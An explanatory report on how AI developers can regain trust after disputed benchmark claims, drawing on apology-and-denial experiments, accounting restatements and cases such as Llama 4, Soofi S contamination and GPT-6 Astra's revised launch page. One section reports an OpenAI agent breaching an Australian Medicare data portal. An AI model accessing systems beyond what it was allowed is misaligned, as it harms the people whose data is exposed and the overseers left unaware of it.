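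A developer that is confident it did not cheat should say so clearly, not apologise for dishonesty just to end an argument. Among candidates later cleared of deliberate misfiling, those who had apologised for it got an integrity rating of 3.39, compared with 5.30 for those who had denied it.

The ratings also suggest that a developer that inflated a score on purpose could gain more by apologising for a mistake than by denying the charge. If people believed the apology, the developer would get the highest integrity rating available to anyone facing an unproven charge. Kim and colleagues point out that the candidate had done the same thing in every version of the film, and only the account of her motive differed. They did not test a candidate who misrepresented her motive. An apology for an "honest mistake" is a factual claim about intent, so outsiders should ask for the run records and dates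 that would support it.

### Declining to comment or blaming circumstances

Lawyers often advise an accused client to say nothing. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested a version of this called reticence, in which the accused says they cannot or will not confirm or deny the charge. The researchers showed 102 graduate students the interview with the tax accountant. In some versions, she now said that the matter was complex and should stay between her and her former firm.

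When a job candidate was accused of a mistake, staying silent did no better than denying it. Students rated her integrity at 4.17 if she stayed silent, 4.21 if she denied it and 4.98 if she apologized. When she was accused of dishonesty, her rating for staying silent (3.57) fell between those for an apology (2.22) and a denial (4.41), but students were hardly more willing to hire her than if she had confessed. Only about 17 people saw each version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

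Their second experiment is closer to the situation of an AI developer that has broken a promise. In it, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about an invented company whose chief executive asked staff to take a 10% pay cut and promised to give up preferred stock worth about a tenth of his own pay. A newspaper then reported that he had received the stock anyway, because the company had no legal power to take it back. The two versions of the story differed in whether he had known this when he made the promise.

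When he had not known, refusing to comment was the worst choice. Students' willingness to rely on him was 3.03, compared with 3.43 after a denial and 3.70 after an apology. When he had known, refusing to comment did about as well as a denial on willingness to rely on him (2.82 and 2.83) and better than an apology (2.39), but his integrity rating was low whatever he said. Ferrin and colleagues conclude that refusing to comment is usually a poor choice, but their evidence is stronger for mistakes than for deliberate deception.

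They suggest that people believe an accusation as soon as they understand it and drop the belief only if given a reason to, which a refusal to comment does not provide. The chief executive had cited legal issues, and many of the students accepted this as a legitimate reason for saying nothing, but it did not protect him.

No experiment described here included a speaker who said the facts were still unclear and promised to report them by a certain date. Such a statement may do better than "no comment" because it gives people a reason to wait.

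A party that apologises must still decide how much blame to accept. *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006) gave 189 students the tax accountant's case and varied whether she took all the blame or attributed part of it to circumstances. Taking all the blame restored more trust after a competence breach, while partly blaming circumstances restored more after an integrity breach. The researchers infer that being seen as guilty of dishonesty is so damaging that even an excuse people doubt may be worth making. A developer whose test software failed would therefore do better to say "we didn't check it" than to blame a supplier. The finding about dishonesty is less welcome, because it suggests that a developer who deliberately misstated something would regain more trust by partly blaming deadline pressure.

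All these participants judged alone, whereas the public forms much of its opinion of AI companies in discussion. In their study of groups, Kim and colleagues had students rate the tax accountant both individually and after five minutes' discussion in groups of three to six. They analysed 142 groups with 570 members. Groups gave her a lower average hiring score, 4.13 against 4.78 for individuals who had not yet discussed the case. The gap was clearest when the accountant had chosen the less effective response, such as denying a mistake, and largely disappeared when she had chosen the more effective one.

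The groups were harsher because members heard each other's arguments against the candidate, not because of pressure to conform. Members also stayed harsh when they later rated her alone. A badly chosen statement may therefore do more damage on a busy forum than the experiments with individuals suggest.

### Companies accused of wrongdoing

People may not judge a company as they judge a job candidate. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) tested 282 students at Lund University in Sweden. The students read newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictional Swedish energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials to win contracts. In one version, the alleged recipients denied taking money and the authorities were still investigating. In the other, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official taking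 a bribe from a Renergi executive. Two days later, the company either confessed and apologised or strongly denied everything.

Even with the film, students rated the company's integrity higher after a denial than after an apology (3.16 against 2.43), although the researchers had expected the film to make the denial backfire. With weak evidence, the ratings were 3.59 and 2.44. The film did remove most of the denial's advantage in students' willingness to rely on the company, leaving a difference (2.61 against 2.46) that was not statistically significant. All these scores are below the midpoint of the scale, so the denial only limited the damage.

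Fuoli and colleagues offer several explanations. Students rated the evidence 4.84 out of 7, which is strong but not conclusive. The company called the charges groundless but gave no argument readers could check. The students also lived in a country with high trust in the courts, and some may have assumed that a guilty company would not dare to lie. The researchers measured only immediate reactions and stress that they are not recommending denial.

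An apology can increase trust in one way and reduce it in another. Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018), in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, compared an apology, an excuse and a refusal to accept blame in an experiment with 368 participants. People found the apology more credible, which increased their trust, but they also held the apologising organisation more responsible for the breach, which reduced it. The net effect probably depends on how sure the audience already is that the organisation is responsible. If everyone already knows, a confession adds little blame and the organisation still gains credibility.

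In *Reputations in Flux*, Bundy (2014) examined 370 restatements by 287 American companies and 75 environmental violations by 58 companies. Bundy scored each company's first response from 1 (fully defensive) to 7 (fully accommodating, meaning the company accepted responsibility), and measured reputation by counting favourable words in newspaper coverage and company press releases over the following year. Accommodating companies ended up with better financial, social and general reputations after restatements, but worse social and general reputations after environmental violations.

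In a later working paper, also titled *Reputations in Flux*, Bundy and Pfarrer explain the contrast by what people learn from each admission. A company that takes responsibility for wrong accounts shows investors that it has its finances under control again. If it takes responsibility for pollution, it confirms a moral failing and may have to pay for it. The reaction also depends on the audience. They cite earlier research in which investors responded better to companies that resisted accusations of using sweatshops than to those that accommodated their critics.

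This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies choose their own responses, and those that accept responsibility may differ from the rest in ways that statistical controls miss. The word counts also include the companies' own press releases, so a company can raise its score by repeatedly promising integrity, without persuading anyone. Restatements include both honest errors and fraud, and Bundy's averages do not show whether an accommodating response works after fraud.

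Most of these results are consistent if we account for the type of breach. Fuoli and colleagues note that earlier crisis research favouring apologies mostly studied accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people probably see as failures of competence. Most restatements also come from honest mistakes. Bribery and pollution look more like failures of integrity, and confessing to them worked less well.

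Denial still worked after a hidden-camera film in Sweden but lost the guilty tax accountant the job, probably because the evidence against the accountant was more certain, since the judges had read an official ruling. The type of breach cannot explain the difference. Some apologies in the earlier research also came with offers of compensation or other explanations, which may have contributed to their success. Together the studies suggest that admitting a mistake is usually best, but that denying dishonesty brings in more trust than confessing to it until guilt is nearly certain. No single experiment has yet varied the strength of the evidence from rumour to proof to find the point at which confessing becomes better than denying.

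### Whether a false denial pays

A guilty developer could take this research as advice to lie. By the standard of warranted trust, a successful lie would be a second breach, because customers would keep relying on a false score and people exposed to a dangerous model would keep believing that it is safe.

The ratings of the tax accountant allow a rough estimate of when lying would benefit a developer. When the charge was deliberate misfiling, a denial scored 0.88 points higher than an apology on the hiring scale if no proof appeared, and 1.25 points lower if proof did appear. A guilty candidate who cared only about getting the job would therefore do better to lie if she thought the chance of exposure was below about 41%. This estimate treats the two experiments as comparable, although different students took part. Lying never helped when the charge was a mistake, because a denial scored lower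 than an apology whether or not proof appeared.

The chance that an AI developer's false denial will be exposed depends on how many people know the truth. Suppose 20 employees know that the denial is false and each has a 5% chance of telling an outsider within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 64%, high enough that the developer can expect to lose by lying. If only five people know, the chance falls to 23%, and the developer can expect to gain. In practice, employees do not decide independently, since the same confidentiality agreement or fear of dismissal can silence all of them, while one person's disclosure can encourage others. A leak is also weaker evidence than an official ruling.

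Outsiders can expose some lies without help from insiders. If a developer lets people download a model, anyone with enough computing power can rerun a published test. If the model is available only through the developer's service, outsiders can still test it, but the developer can change or withdraw the version in question. Outsiders can't rerun the training. A developer that lies about a released model's performance therefore risks exposure, but a false denial about the contents of the training data may stand for years.

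The hiring scale also leaves out two disadvantages of a false denial. A developer faces the same audience at every launch, so exposure of the denial would reduce trust in all its later figures. The developer also can't fix the fault openly, because warning customers about the old score, explaining why it has changed its tests or asking outsiders to check the new ones would reveal that the denial was false.

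Even so, a lie may well succeed if only a handful of people know about it and nobody outside the developer can test the claim. That is a reason to give outsiders better access and to protect employees who speak up.

### Llama 4: what Meta denied and what came out later

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It published their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could download and run them. In its announcement, Meta reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second in the site's ranking.

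Meta had earned the score with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version it had tuned for conversation, rather than the Maverick that people could download. Users soon noticed that the experimental version wrote much longer answers and used many more emojis.

Within days, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for others to examine, tightened its rules and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it entered in 32nd place.

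An anonymous post, supposedly by someone who had resigned from Meta, also accused the company of training its models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, answered on 7 April that this was "simply not true" and that Meta would never do it. He said reports of uneven quality arose because services hosting the models needed time to set them up properly. A Meta spokesperson said of the LMArena entry that the company experimented with many custom variants.

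Yann LeCun made his remark about fudged results in a January 2026 interview. He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

Meta's denial that it trained on test questions may be true, as far as the public record shows, and LeCun's interview does not disprove it. He described choosing a different version of the model for each test, which can produce a misleading set of scores without any training on test questions. Meta had disclosed in small print that the LMArena version was experimental, and it never denied using one.

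LeCun's account also has limits as evidence. He was chief scientist but did not run the team that built Llama 4, and he was leaving after disagreements about the company's direction. However, he had little to gain from inventing a story that reflected badly on a company where he had worked for more than a decade, and his account fits what LMArena had already established about its own test.

The case supports the distinction between claims that outsiders can test and claims they can't. Outsiders found the mismatch at LMArena in less than a week because the weights were public. The accusation about training data is still unresolved because nobody outside Meta can search the data. Insiders took longer than outsiders to speak, and the first named one did so after nine months.

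Meta's answer also focused on the wrong accusation. It firmly denied one that outsiders could not check and said little about another that they could. Many readers will take a denial of the worst accusation as a denial of everything, and feel deceived when a lesser one proves true. Meta could have said on the first day that the downloadable Maverick had no LMArena score yet.

### Silence about the Medicare portal

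An organisation can also stay silent when nobody has accused it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

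Participants in the experiments on refusing to comment already knew about the accusation, so those experiments don't cover this situation, where the affected party did not know it had anything to ask about. During those months it could not check its own records for the intrusion, close the weakness or decide whether to warn patients. Even if no harm followed, OpenAI was not the right party to decide that nobody else needed to know.

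How much the delay counts against OpenAI depends on when it discovered the breach. If it found out in September and reported it at once, its fault was poor monitoring, a competence breach. If it had known since June, it chose not to tell an injured party, which most people would call an integrity breach.

### What to say before the facts are complete

The research favours admitting mistakes and denying false accusations, but on the first day a developer may not know which it is dealing with. It can avoid a second false statement by separating what it has established from what it has not. A sound first statement includes the following:

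- What is wrong, and which product, score or people it affects. The developer should tell anyone it may have harmed before it tells the press, or at the same time.
- What people should do now, for example disregard a score or change a password. Customers need this even if the cause is still unknown.
- Responsibility for what the developer already knows it did. If it published a figure for the wrong model, it can say so without waiting to learn why.
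- Specific denials of any charges it has checked and found false, with the evidence or a way for outsiders to test them.
- What it does not yet know, including whether anyone acted deliberately. It should not call the event an honest mistake until the investigation supports that.
- When it discovered the problem, who is investigating and on what date it will report next.

In April 2025, Meta could have written something like this: "The LMArena score in our announcement belongs to an experimental version of Maverick that we tuned for conversation. You can't download that version. Please don't use the score to judge the model we released, which we have now submitted for ranking. We should have made this clear. We are checking our training data for test questions and finding out who approved the comparison. We will publish what we find on 30 April."

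Such a statement would probably have reduced trust in Meta somewhat that day, especially among readers who already suspected cheating. But LMArena published the lower ranking within a week anyway. With the statement, Meta would have disclosed the problem first and avoided denying anything it had not yet checked.

Lawyers may object that plaintiffs can use an admission in court. That risk is a good reason to keep the statement factual and leave questions of legal liability open. It doesn't justify leaving a false number on the website, since each additional customer who relies on it may add to the claims. Ferrin and colleagues also argue that advice to stay silent may help a client win the case while damaging its relationships with everyone outside the courtroom.

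The promised date matters as much as the wording. If the investigation is still running on that date, the developer should publish what it has found so far and explain what is delaying the rest. Otherwise it will have broken another promise, one that any reader can easily check.

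## Correcting published benchmark results

A developer that tells people to disregard a score still has to publish the right figure, or explain why it has none, and put the correction where people who relied on the old figure will see it. AI companies have no rules for doing this, but listed companies in the United States have rules for correcting their accounts. Researchers have measured what happened to companies that made these corrections prominently and to those that made them quietly.

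### Warnings and quiet revisions in accounting

A listed American company that decides its published accounts are unreliable must announce this on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. This requirement, Item 4.02, dates from 2004. Dorsey (2006), in *Remarks Before the 2006 AICPA National Conference*, explained how the SEC's staff applied it. The company must file within four business days of its decision, so it can't wait until it has corrected the accounts. Investors normally get a warning first and the corrected accounts later. If both arrive on the same day, the staff will probably question the timing, because a company can seldom finish the corrections within four days of its decision.

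Dorsey wanted the warning to be specific. The company should name the periods affected and describe each error separately, including its cause and why nobody caught it earlier. It should state whether each figure was too high or too low and by how much, or admit that it can't yet estimate the amount. If facts are missing, it should list them and give a date for the next update. An announcement that the company "discovered errors in its revenue recognition" would be too vague.

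In 2006 the staff only preferred that the warning appear on Form 8-K. An April 2008 interpretation, which PwC reproduces in its accounting guidance, made this a requirement, so mentioning the problem in a quarterly or annual report is not enough.

If an error was not material to the old accounts, companies can avoid the warning by correcting the old figures in the comparison columns of their next report and disclosing the error there. Accountants call this a "little r" restatement, and the full reissue of old accounts a "Big R" restatement. The SEC's *Assessing Materiality*, a staff statement from 2022, reports that "little r" restatements grew from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. The total number of restatements fell every year from 2013 to 2020, so companies may have been making smaller mistakes. But the staff had also seen analyses that seemed biased towards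 finding errors immaterial.

Companies have reasons to prefer a quiet revision to a full reissue, which can lower the share price and force executives to return part of their pay. Chung and Cohen, who teach business at Christopher Newport University, add that a quiet revision reduces the risk of a shareholder class action because the share price moves less.

The US Supreme Court considers an error material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the correct fact as significantly altering the total mix of information. SEC staff say they were not persuaded by arguments that an error was immaterial because investors don't use the figure, other companies made the same mistake, nobody intended it, or a second error cancelled it out. An AI developer could easily make the same arguments about a benchmark score, for example by defending a best-run score on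 the grounds that everyone reports their best run.

### What a buried correction is worth

*Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009) compared companies that announced a restatement in the headline of a press release with companies that mentioned it further down or in a footnote. The sample runs from January 1997 to June 2002, before Item 4.02 existed, so companies had more freedom to choose how to disclose restatements. The results below combine the paper's figures with the group sizes that Bansal (2009) reported for Reuters.

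| Place of the disclosure | Companies | Share-price return over three days | Return up to 20 days after | Companies facing a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 157 | −8.3% | −7.9% | 27% |
| Body of the release | 189 | −4.0% | −6.4% | 16% |
| Footnote | 35 | −1.5% | −3.2% | 0% |

Companies with worse errors probably felt more pressure to disclose them in the headline, which would explain part of the pattern. When Files and colleagues adjusted for the seriousness of the misstatement, prominence still predicted the price fall over three days but not over the longer period. Investors had at first underestimated some of the less prominent errors and later corrected their estimates. The gap between headline and body disclosures shrank from 4.3 percentage points to 1.5.

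The legal advantage lasted. Moving the disclosure down one level cut the odds of a lawsuit by about half, even after adjusting for companies choosing the level themselves. Bansal reports that the researchers suggested regulators standardise these disclosures, since the existing arrangement rewarded companies for being less open.

Companies with no further news in the 20 days after the announcement lost another 3.7% on average, which suggests that investors were still working through the original press release. Most of this later fall occurred at companies followed by at least three analysts. Burying a correction therefore seems to help a company least when it has attentive readers. Benchmark scores have some attentive readers, including people who compare archived copies of launch pages, but most buyers will never reread a page.

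A detailed correction, as distinct from a prominent one, may help the company. Rotterdam School of Management (2014) describes a study of 14 restatements at American and European companies, in which the researchers read press releases, news coverage and transcripts of analysts' questions. Outsiders took the amount of disclosure as a clue to how serious the problem was, and assumed it was less widespread when the company gave more details. In some cases a financially trivial error caused a complete loss of confidence, because people suspected that there were other problems behind it. Fourteen cases, all prominent in the international press, can't establish how common either reaction is, but they suggest why a developer should publish both the error it found and how far it searched for similar ones.

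### Scientists who report their own errors

Scientific journals retract papers whose findings are too unreliable to stand. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined whether a retraction also reduces citations to the author's earlier papers, by comparing them with closely matched control papers. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The losses affected papers up to a decade old and papers up to four steps away from the retracted one in the author's own citation network. The losses disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

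*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier papers dropped by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but the paper found no such difference after honest mistakes.

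Citations are a better measure for this subject than share prices, because a scientist who cites a paper is often relying on it. The studies also measure the kind of damage a developer should fear most, doubt about all its other results. If their findings carry over to AI, a leading laboratory has more to lose from a deliberately false score than a little-known one.

Neither study proves that reporting an error protects the person who reports it, because scientists were not randomly assigned to report their errors. Those who come forward have probably made honest mistakes more often than those whom others expose, and they may be more careful in general. Readers could therefore be right to keep citing them regardless of who reported the error. But a developer that finds its own mistake has little to gain from waiting for someone else to find it. In accounting, most corrections begin inside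 the company. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2006 that management, internal auditors or other insiders had prompted 58% of restatements.

### Soofi S and the test questions in its training data

Soofi S is an open language model for German and English, built by a German consortium with funding from the federal economics ministry. In July 2026, soon after its release, outsiders found questions from GPQA in one of its published training datasets. GPQA is a benchmark of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and its toughest subset is GPQA-Diamond. The team confirmed the finding and revised its report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), to explain what happened.

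The dataset, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training portions of 25 common benchmarks. Many benchmarks have one portion for training models and another for testing them. GPQA has only a test portion, but the site that hosts it labels that portion "train" by default. The team's software selected data by label, so it took the whole test, reworded it and translated it into German. Droste and colleagues say this explains the error but doesn't excuse it, because checking the label was their job.

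The developers had been tracking the model's scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. In the later stage of training that included QA-base, the GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Other scores rose by similar or larger amounts, including a programming score that gained 18.3 points. The affected dataset made up only about 0.05% of the training material in that stage. Some of the 11-point rise may be real improvement, so it does not measure how much the leaked questions helped. Separating the two effects would require retraining the model without those questions.

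The team then checked all 25 parts of QA-base for the same fault and found it in four. It had never published scores on the other three benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling), but disclosed them anyway so that anyone testing Soofi S on them would not mistake the results for ability.

It also made these corrections:

- It removed the GPQA-Diamond scores, in English and German, from every table and chart.
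- It recalculated the average scores without GPQA for all the models it had compared, not just its own, and withdrew a further group of results that had included GPQA.
- It released a corrected dataset and described the incident in the documentation of both the dataset and the model.
- Its software now selects data from a list that the team compiles by checking each benchmark's original publication. It also searches the final training material for overlaps with its tests.

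The second correction is especially worth copying, because removing a test only from one's own average would have made the comparison unfair in a new way. The last correction is weaker than it looks. The overlap search compares short runs of words, so it might well have missed the leaked questions, which had been reworded and translated, but the checked list addresses the actual cause.

The correction has other limits. The released model has still seen the test questions, so it has no valid GPQA score and can't get one without new training. The disclosure also doesn't show the old averages beside the new ones, so readers must find the first version to see how much the averages changed. The team did not discover the problem itself, so in the terms of the retraction research this was a correction forced by others.

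Yet outsiders could force the correction only because the team had published the data. A developer that kept its training data secret could make the same labelling mistake, see the same gradual rise and never learn of the error. Droste and colleagues deserve some credit for making their error possible to find, and readers should not conclude that developers without such disclosures have cleaner data.

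The same report contains a correction of the opposite kind. The team's first setup for Minerva-500, a mathematics test, cut off long answers, and Soofi S scored 9.8%. With a longer limit, it scored 79.4%. Droste and colleagues published both scores and the two settings they had changed, and retested every other model in the same way. Readers can therefore see that the 70-point gain came from the setup.

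### How large an error has to be

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the rise from 32.3% to 43.4% is 22 more correct answers, from 64 to 86.

Part of any difference between two scores is luck, because a different set of 198 questions would have suited the model a little better or worse. The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.434 × 0.566/198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A score of 43.4% is therefore compatible with a true ability between about 36% and 50%.

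The lower score has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.5² + 3.3²) = 4.8 points. The rise of 11.1 points is 2.3 times that, and luck alone would produce so large a gap only about 2% of the time. The evidence is probably somewhat stronger than this, because the model answered the same questions both times and their difficulty largely cancels out.

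The score almost certainly rose, although the arithmetic can't show why. An 11-point error would also be large enough to mislead a buyer choosing between two models, unlike a one-point error on this test, where the next batch of questions could easily reverse a difference that small.

Whether a benchmark error is material depends on how it affects comparisons between models as well as on its size on a single test. If a developer's average covers 20 benchmarks and one score is 11 points too high, the average is 0.55 points too high. Soofi S leads Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, by only 0.6 points on the recalculated English average. An error of 0.55 points could create or erase nearly all of such a lead, which would matter to readers who care about the ranking.

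### GPT-6 Astra's changing launch page

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. According to Forlini, the company first attributed the withdrawal to a bug in its publishing software, then to an internet outage. It finally said it could not disclose the reason, but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it.

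The hallucination rate stayed at 4.2% in at least five archived versions, the last from 3:11 p.m. By the next version, from 5:20 p.m., this rate and four other measures had changed. The table below compares Forlini's main findings with a 5 September copy of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model; Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are from its rival Anthropic.

| Measure | Model | First figure | Changed to | On 5 September |
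|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, June–August (cybersecurity) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional (health care) | Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
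| HealthBench Professional | Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Several changes made Astra look worse by comparison, and a company that only wanted to flatter its new model would not have made them. The two HealthBench revisions raised Anthropic's scores, and OpenAI kept them. On ExploitBench, Sol's score was revised upward, which reduced Astra's 39% from seven times Sol's score to little more than three times.

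The changes that helped Astra most were temporary. For part of the launch, the page showed Astra hallucinating half as often as OpenAI had first reported, and Fable 5.1 performing ten points worse at mathematics. These figures were up during the hours when most people could first open the page. OpenAI has since restored the original figures, which were still there on 10 September, but a reader who saw the page only on launch day has no way of knowing they were restored.

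OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run. This is true of many tests, but it explains little here, because a few percentage points is as much as the whole hallucination rate. Astra's and Sol's rates also fell in the same edit and rose again together, which looks more like a change in how OpenAI ran or graded the test than chance variation in both models. If the change to 2% was one of OpenAI's "fixes", the company needs to explain the change back to 4.2%. It has given no separate reason for either change.

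Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the last section's calculation for the hallucination rate. The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that the company's technical documentation gives barely any details of the test and omits the number of items. The revision could be trivial or serious depending on that number. With 200 items, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points and could easily be due to luck. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and luck would be a very poor explanation.

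Outsiders can work out more from the scores on the other tests. The FrontierMath scores are all consistent, within rounding, with a test of 41 problems. If so, each problem is worth 2.4 points, and Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% means it went from 36 correct answers to 32. OpenAI states in a footnote that ExploitBench contains 20 software vulnerabilities, so the change from 5.5% to 11.5% is equivalent to about one more successful attack.

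That footnote is the closest thing to a correction on the page. OpenAI told Forlini that it might return to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers couldn't buy. It did return to 5.5%, but according to the footnote, that figure is an artifact of a step limit that real customers would not face. Giving both numbers and explaining the difference is good practice, though these two explanations conflict over whether 5.5% reflects what customers would get.

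The launch page had no list of changes on 5 September, two days after the revisions began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, opens with a change log whose entries of 9 September give the date, section and substance of each revision. A similar log on the launch page, the page that most customers read, might have prevented much of the suspicion.

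### Two correct scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 raise a different problem, because neither published score is wrong. ARC Prize tested the model with its standard harness and with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
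| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning, Astra still beat its best standard score by 34 points. On the games it solved under both conditions, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) and finished 3.66 times faster with the features.

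The table probably also explains a discrepancy that Forlini noticed. A draft of the announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists in advance gave the score as 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. The published page gave it as 99.9%, which matches the result at high effort. The published figure follows OpenAI's rule, stated on the page, of reporting the best score at any effort level. But chance tends to make the best of six results slightly too high, and a customer has to pick one setting in advance.

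More seriously, OpenAI's own launch table mixes the two harnesses, as many news reports did. It lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but not which harness produced the other scores. When both use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

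TNW admits in the article that its own launch coverage repeated the mixed comparison without a caveat. Correcting such a comparison requires a label on every score in the row, not a new number. Ideally, the row would also show both scores for each model. ARC Prize has decided to publish both from now on, clearly marked.

This is a milder fault than the one in the Llama 4 announcement, where Meta reported the score of a model that customers couldn't download. The 99.9% describes a system that any developer building on Astra can buy, provided they know which of OpenAI's memory features to switch on.

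### When the benchmark is at fault

Sometimes a developer reports its result accurately, but the test itself turns out to be wrong. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, which affected every company that had published a score. The scores in OpenAI's launch table are labeled "v2". A developer whose older score came from the first version did nothing wrong, but it should mark that score as outdated or run the test again. It shouldn't compare the old score with a rival's new one.

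OpenAI went further with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that it published in 2024 and most leading developers then used. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly automatic checks that rejected correct solutions or tested for features the task did not mention.

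The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them, not to all 500. Even so, it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers, such a model could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in up to 15 exchanges per task. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description in some cases. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

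This resembles a warning under Item 4.02 more than a corrected set of accounts. OpenAI told readers what they should no longer rely on and why, but nobody can calculate what the old scores should have been. Withdrawing a score with a good explanation is better than publishing a replacement that the developer can't support. However, the old scores remain in hundreds of announcements, where readers will keep finding them without the warning.

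### A model correction notice

A developer can borrow the two stages from accounting. Within a few days of concluding that a score is unreliable, it should say so at the top of the page where the score appeared. It can add the full notice there once it knows the cause. It should also share both notices wherever it promoted the score. The research on restatements suggests that a footnote would better serve the developer's own interests, so it should adopt a rule for corrections before it has one to make.

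Minor revisions don't need a notice, but they do need a dated line in a public change log. A reasonable rule would require the full notice in any of these cases:

- The change is more than twice the standard error of the score.
- It alters the order of the models in a comparison.
- It affects a claim in the headline or opening paragraph.
- The developer can't calculate a standard error, or won't publish the number of items that would let others do so.

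The last condition stops a developer from avoiding notices by keeping its tests obscure. If someone altered a figure on purpose, the developer should issue a notice however small the change, because readers can learn more about a company from a small deliberate change than from a large mistake.

Here is a notice for an invented developer that published the wrong score for its new model on a programming test.

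| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| **Old figure** | On 3 March we reported that Model A solved 71.5% of the tasks. Please stop using this figure. |
| **New figure** | Model A solved 64.0% of the same 400 tasks, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The harness and effort level were the same as before. |
| **Cause** | The old figure came from a later version of the model that we have not released. We copied it from the wrong set of results, and nobody compared the version numbers before publication. |
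| **Scope of the re-audit** | We checked the model version behind all 46 figures in the announcement, including those for rivals. One other figure was wrong, and we have published a separate notice for it. We have not yet checked earlier announcements and will report on them by 30 March. |
| **Who is affected** | Anyone who compared Model A with Model B, which scored 68% and which we wrongly placed second. We have written to Model B's developer and to the customers who received our sales comparison. |
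| **Dates** | An employee noticed the mismatch on 9 March. We marked the figure as unreliable on 10 March and published this notice on 16 March. |
| **Archived original** | The announcement as it stood on 3 March is still available through a link on this page, together with the records of both test runs. |

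## Changing people, incentives and governance inside the company

After a developer corrects a published figure, the same people may approve the figures for its next model, under the same pressure to beat a rival. To regain trust, the developer may therefore replace its leaders, appoint new directors or change how it approves results. Any of these steps could make its claims more reliable, or could show only that it wants to be trusted, and readers can't tell which from the announcement.

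### Companies that rebuilt their boards after fraud

Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, examined 87 companies that the SEC had identified as fraudulently manipulating their accounts. In the year before the fraud came to light, they had weaker boards than a control group, with fewer outside directors. Their audit committees, the directors who oversee the accounts, met less often and included fewer financial experts. The companies were also less likely to use one of the four biggest audit firms and more likely to have a chief executive who chaired the board, the body meant to supervise the chief executive.

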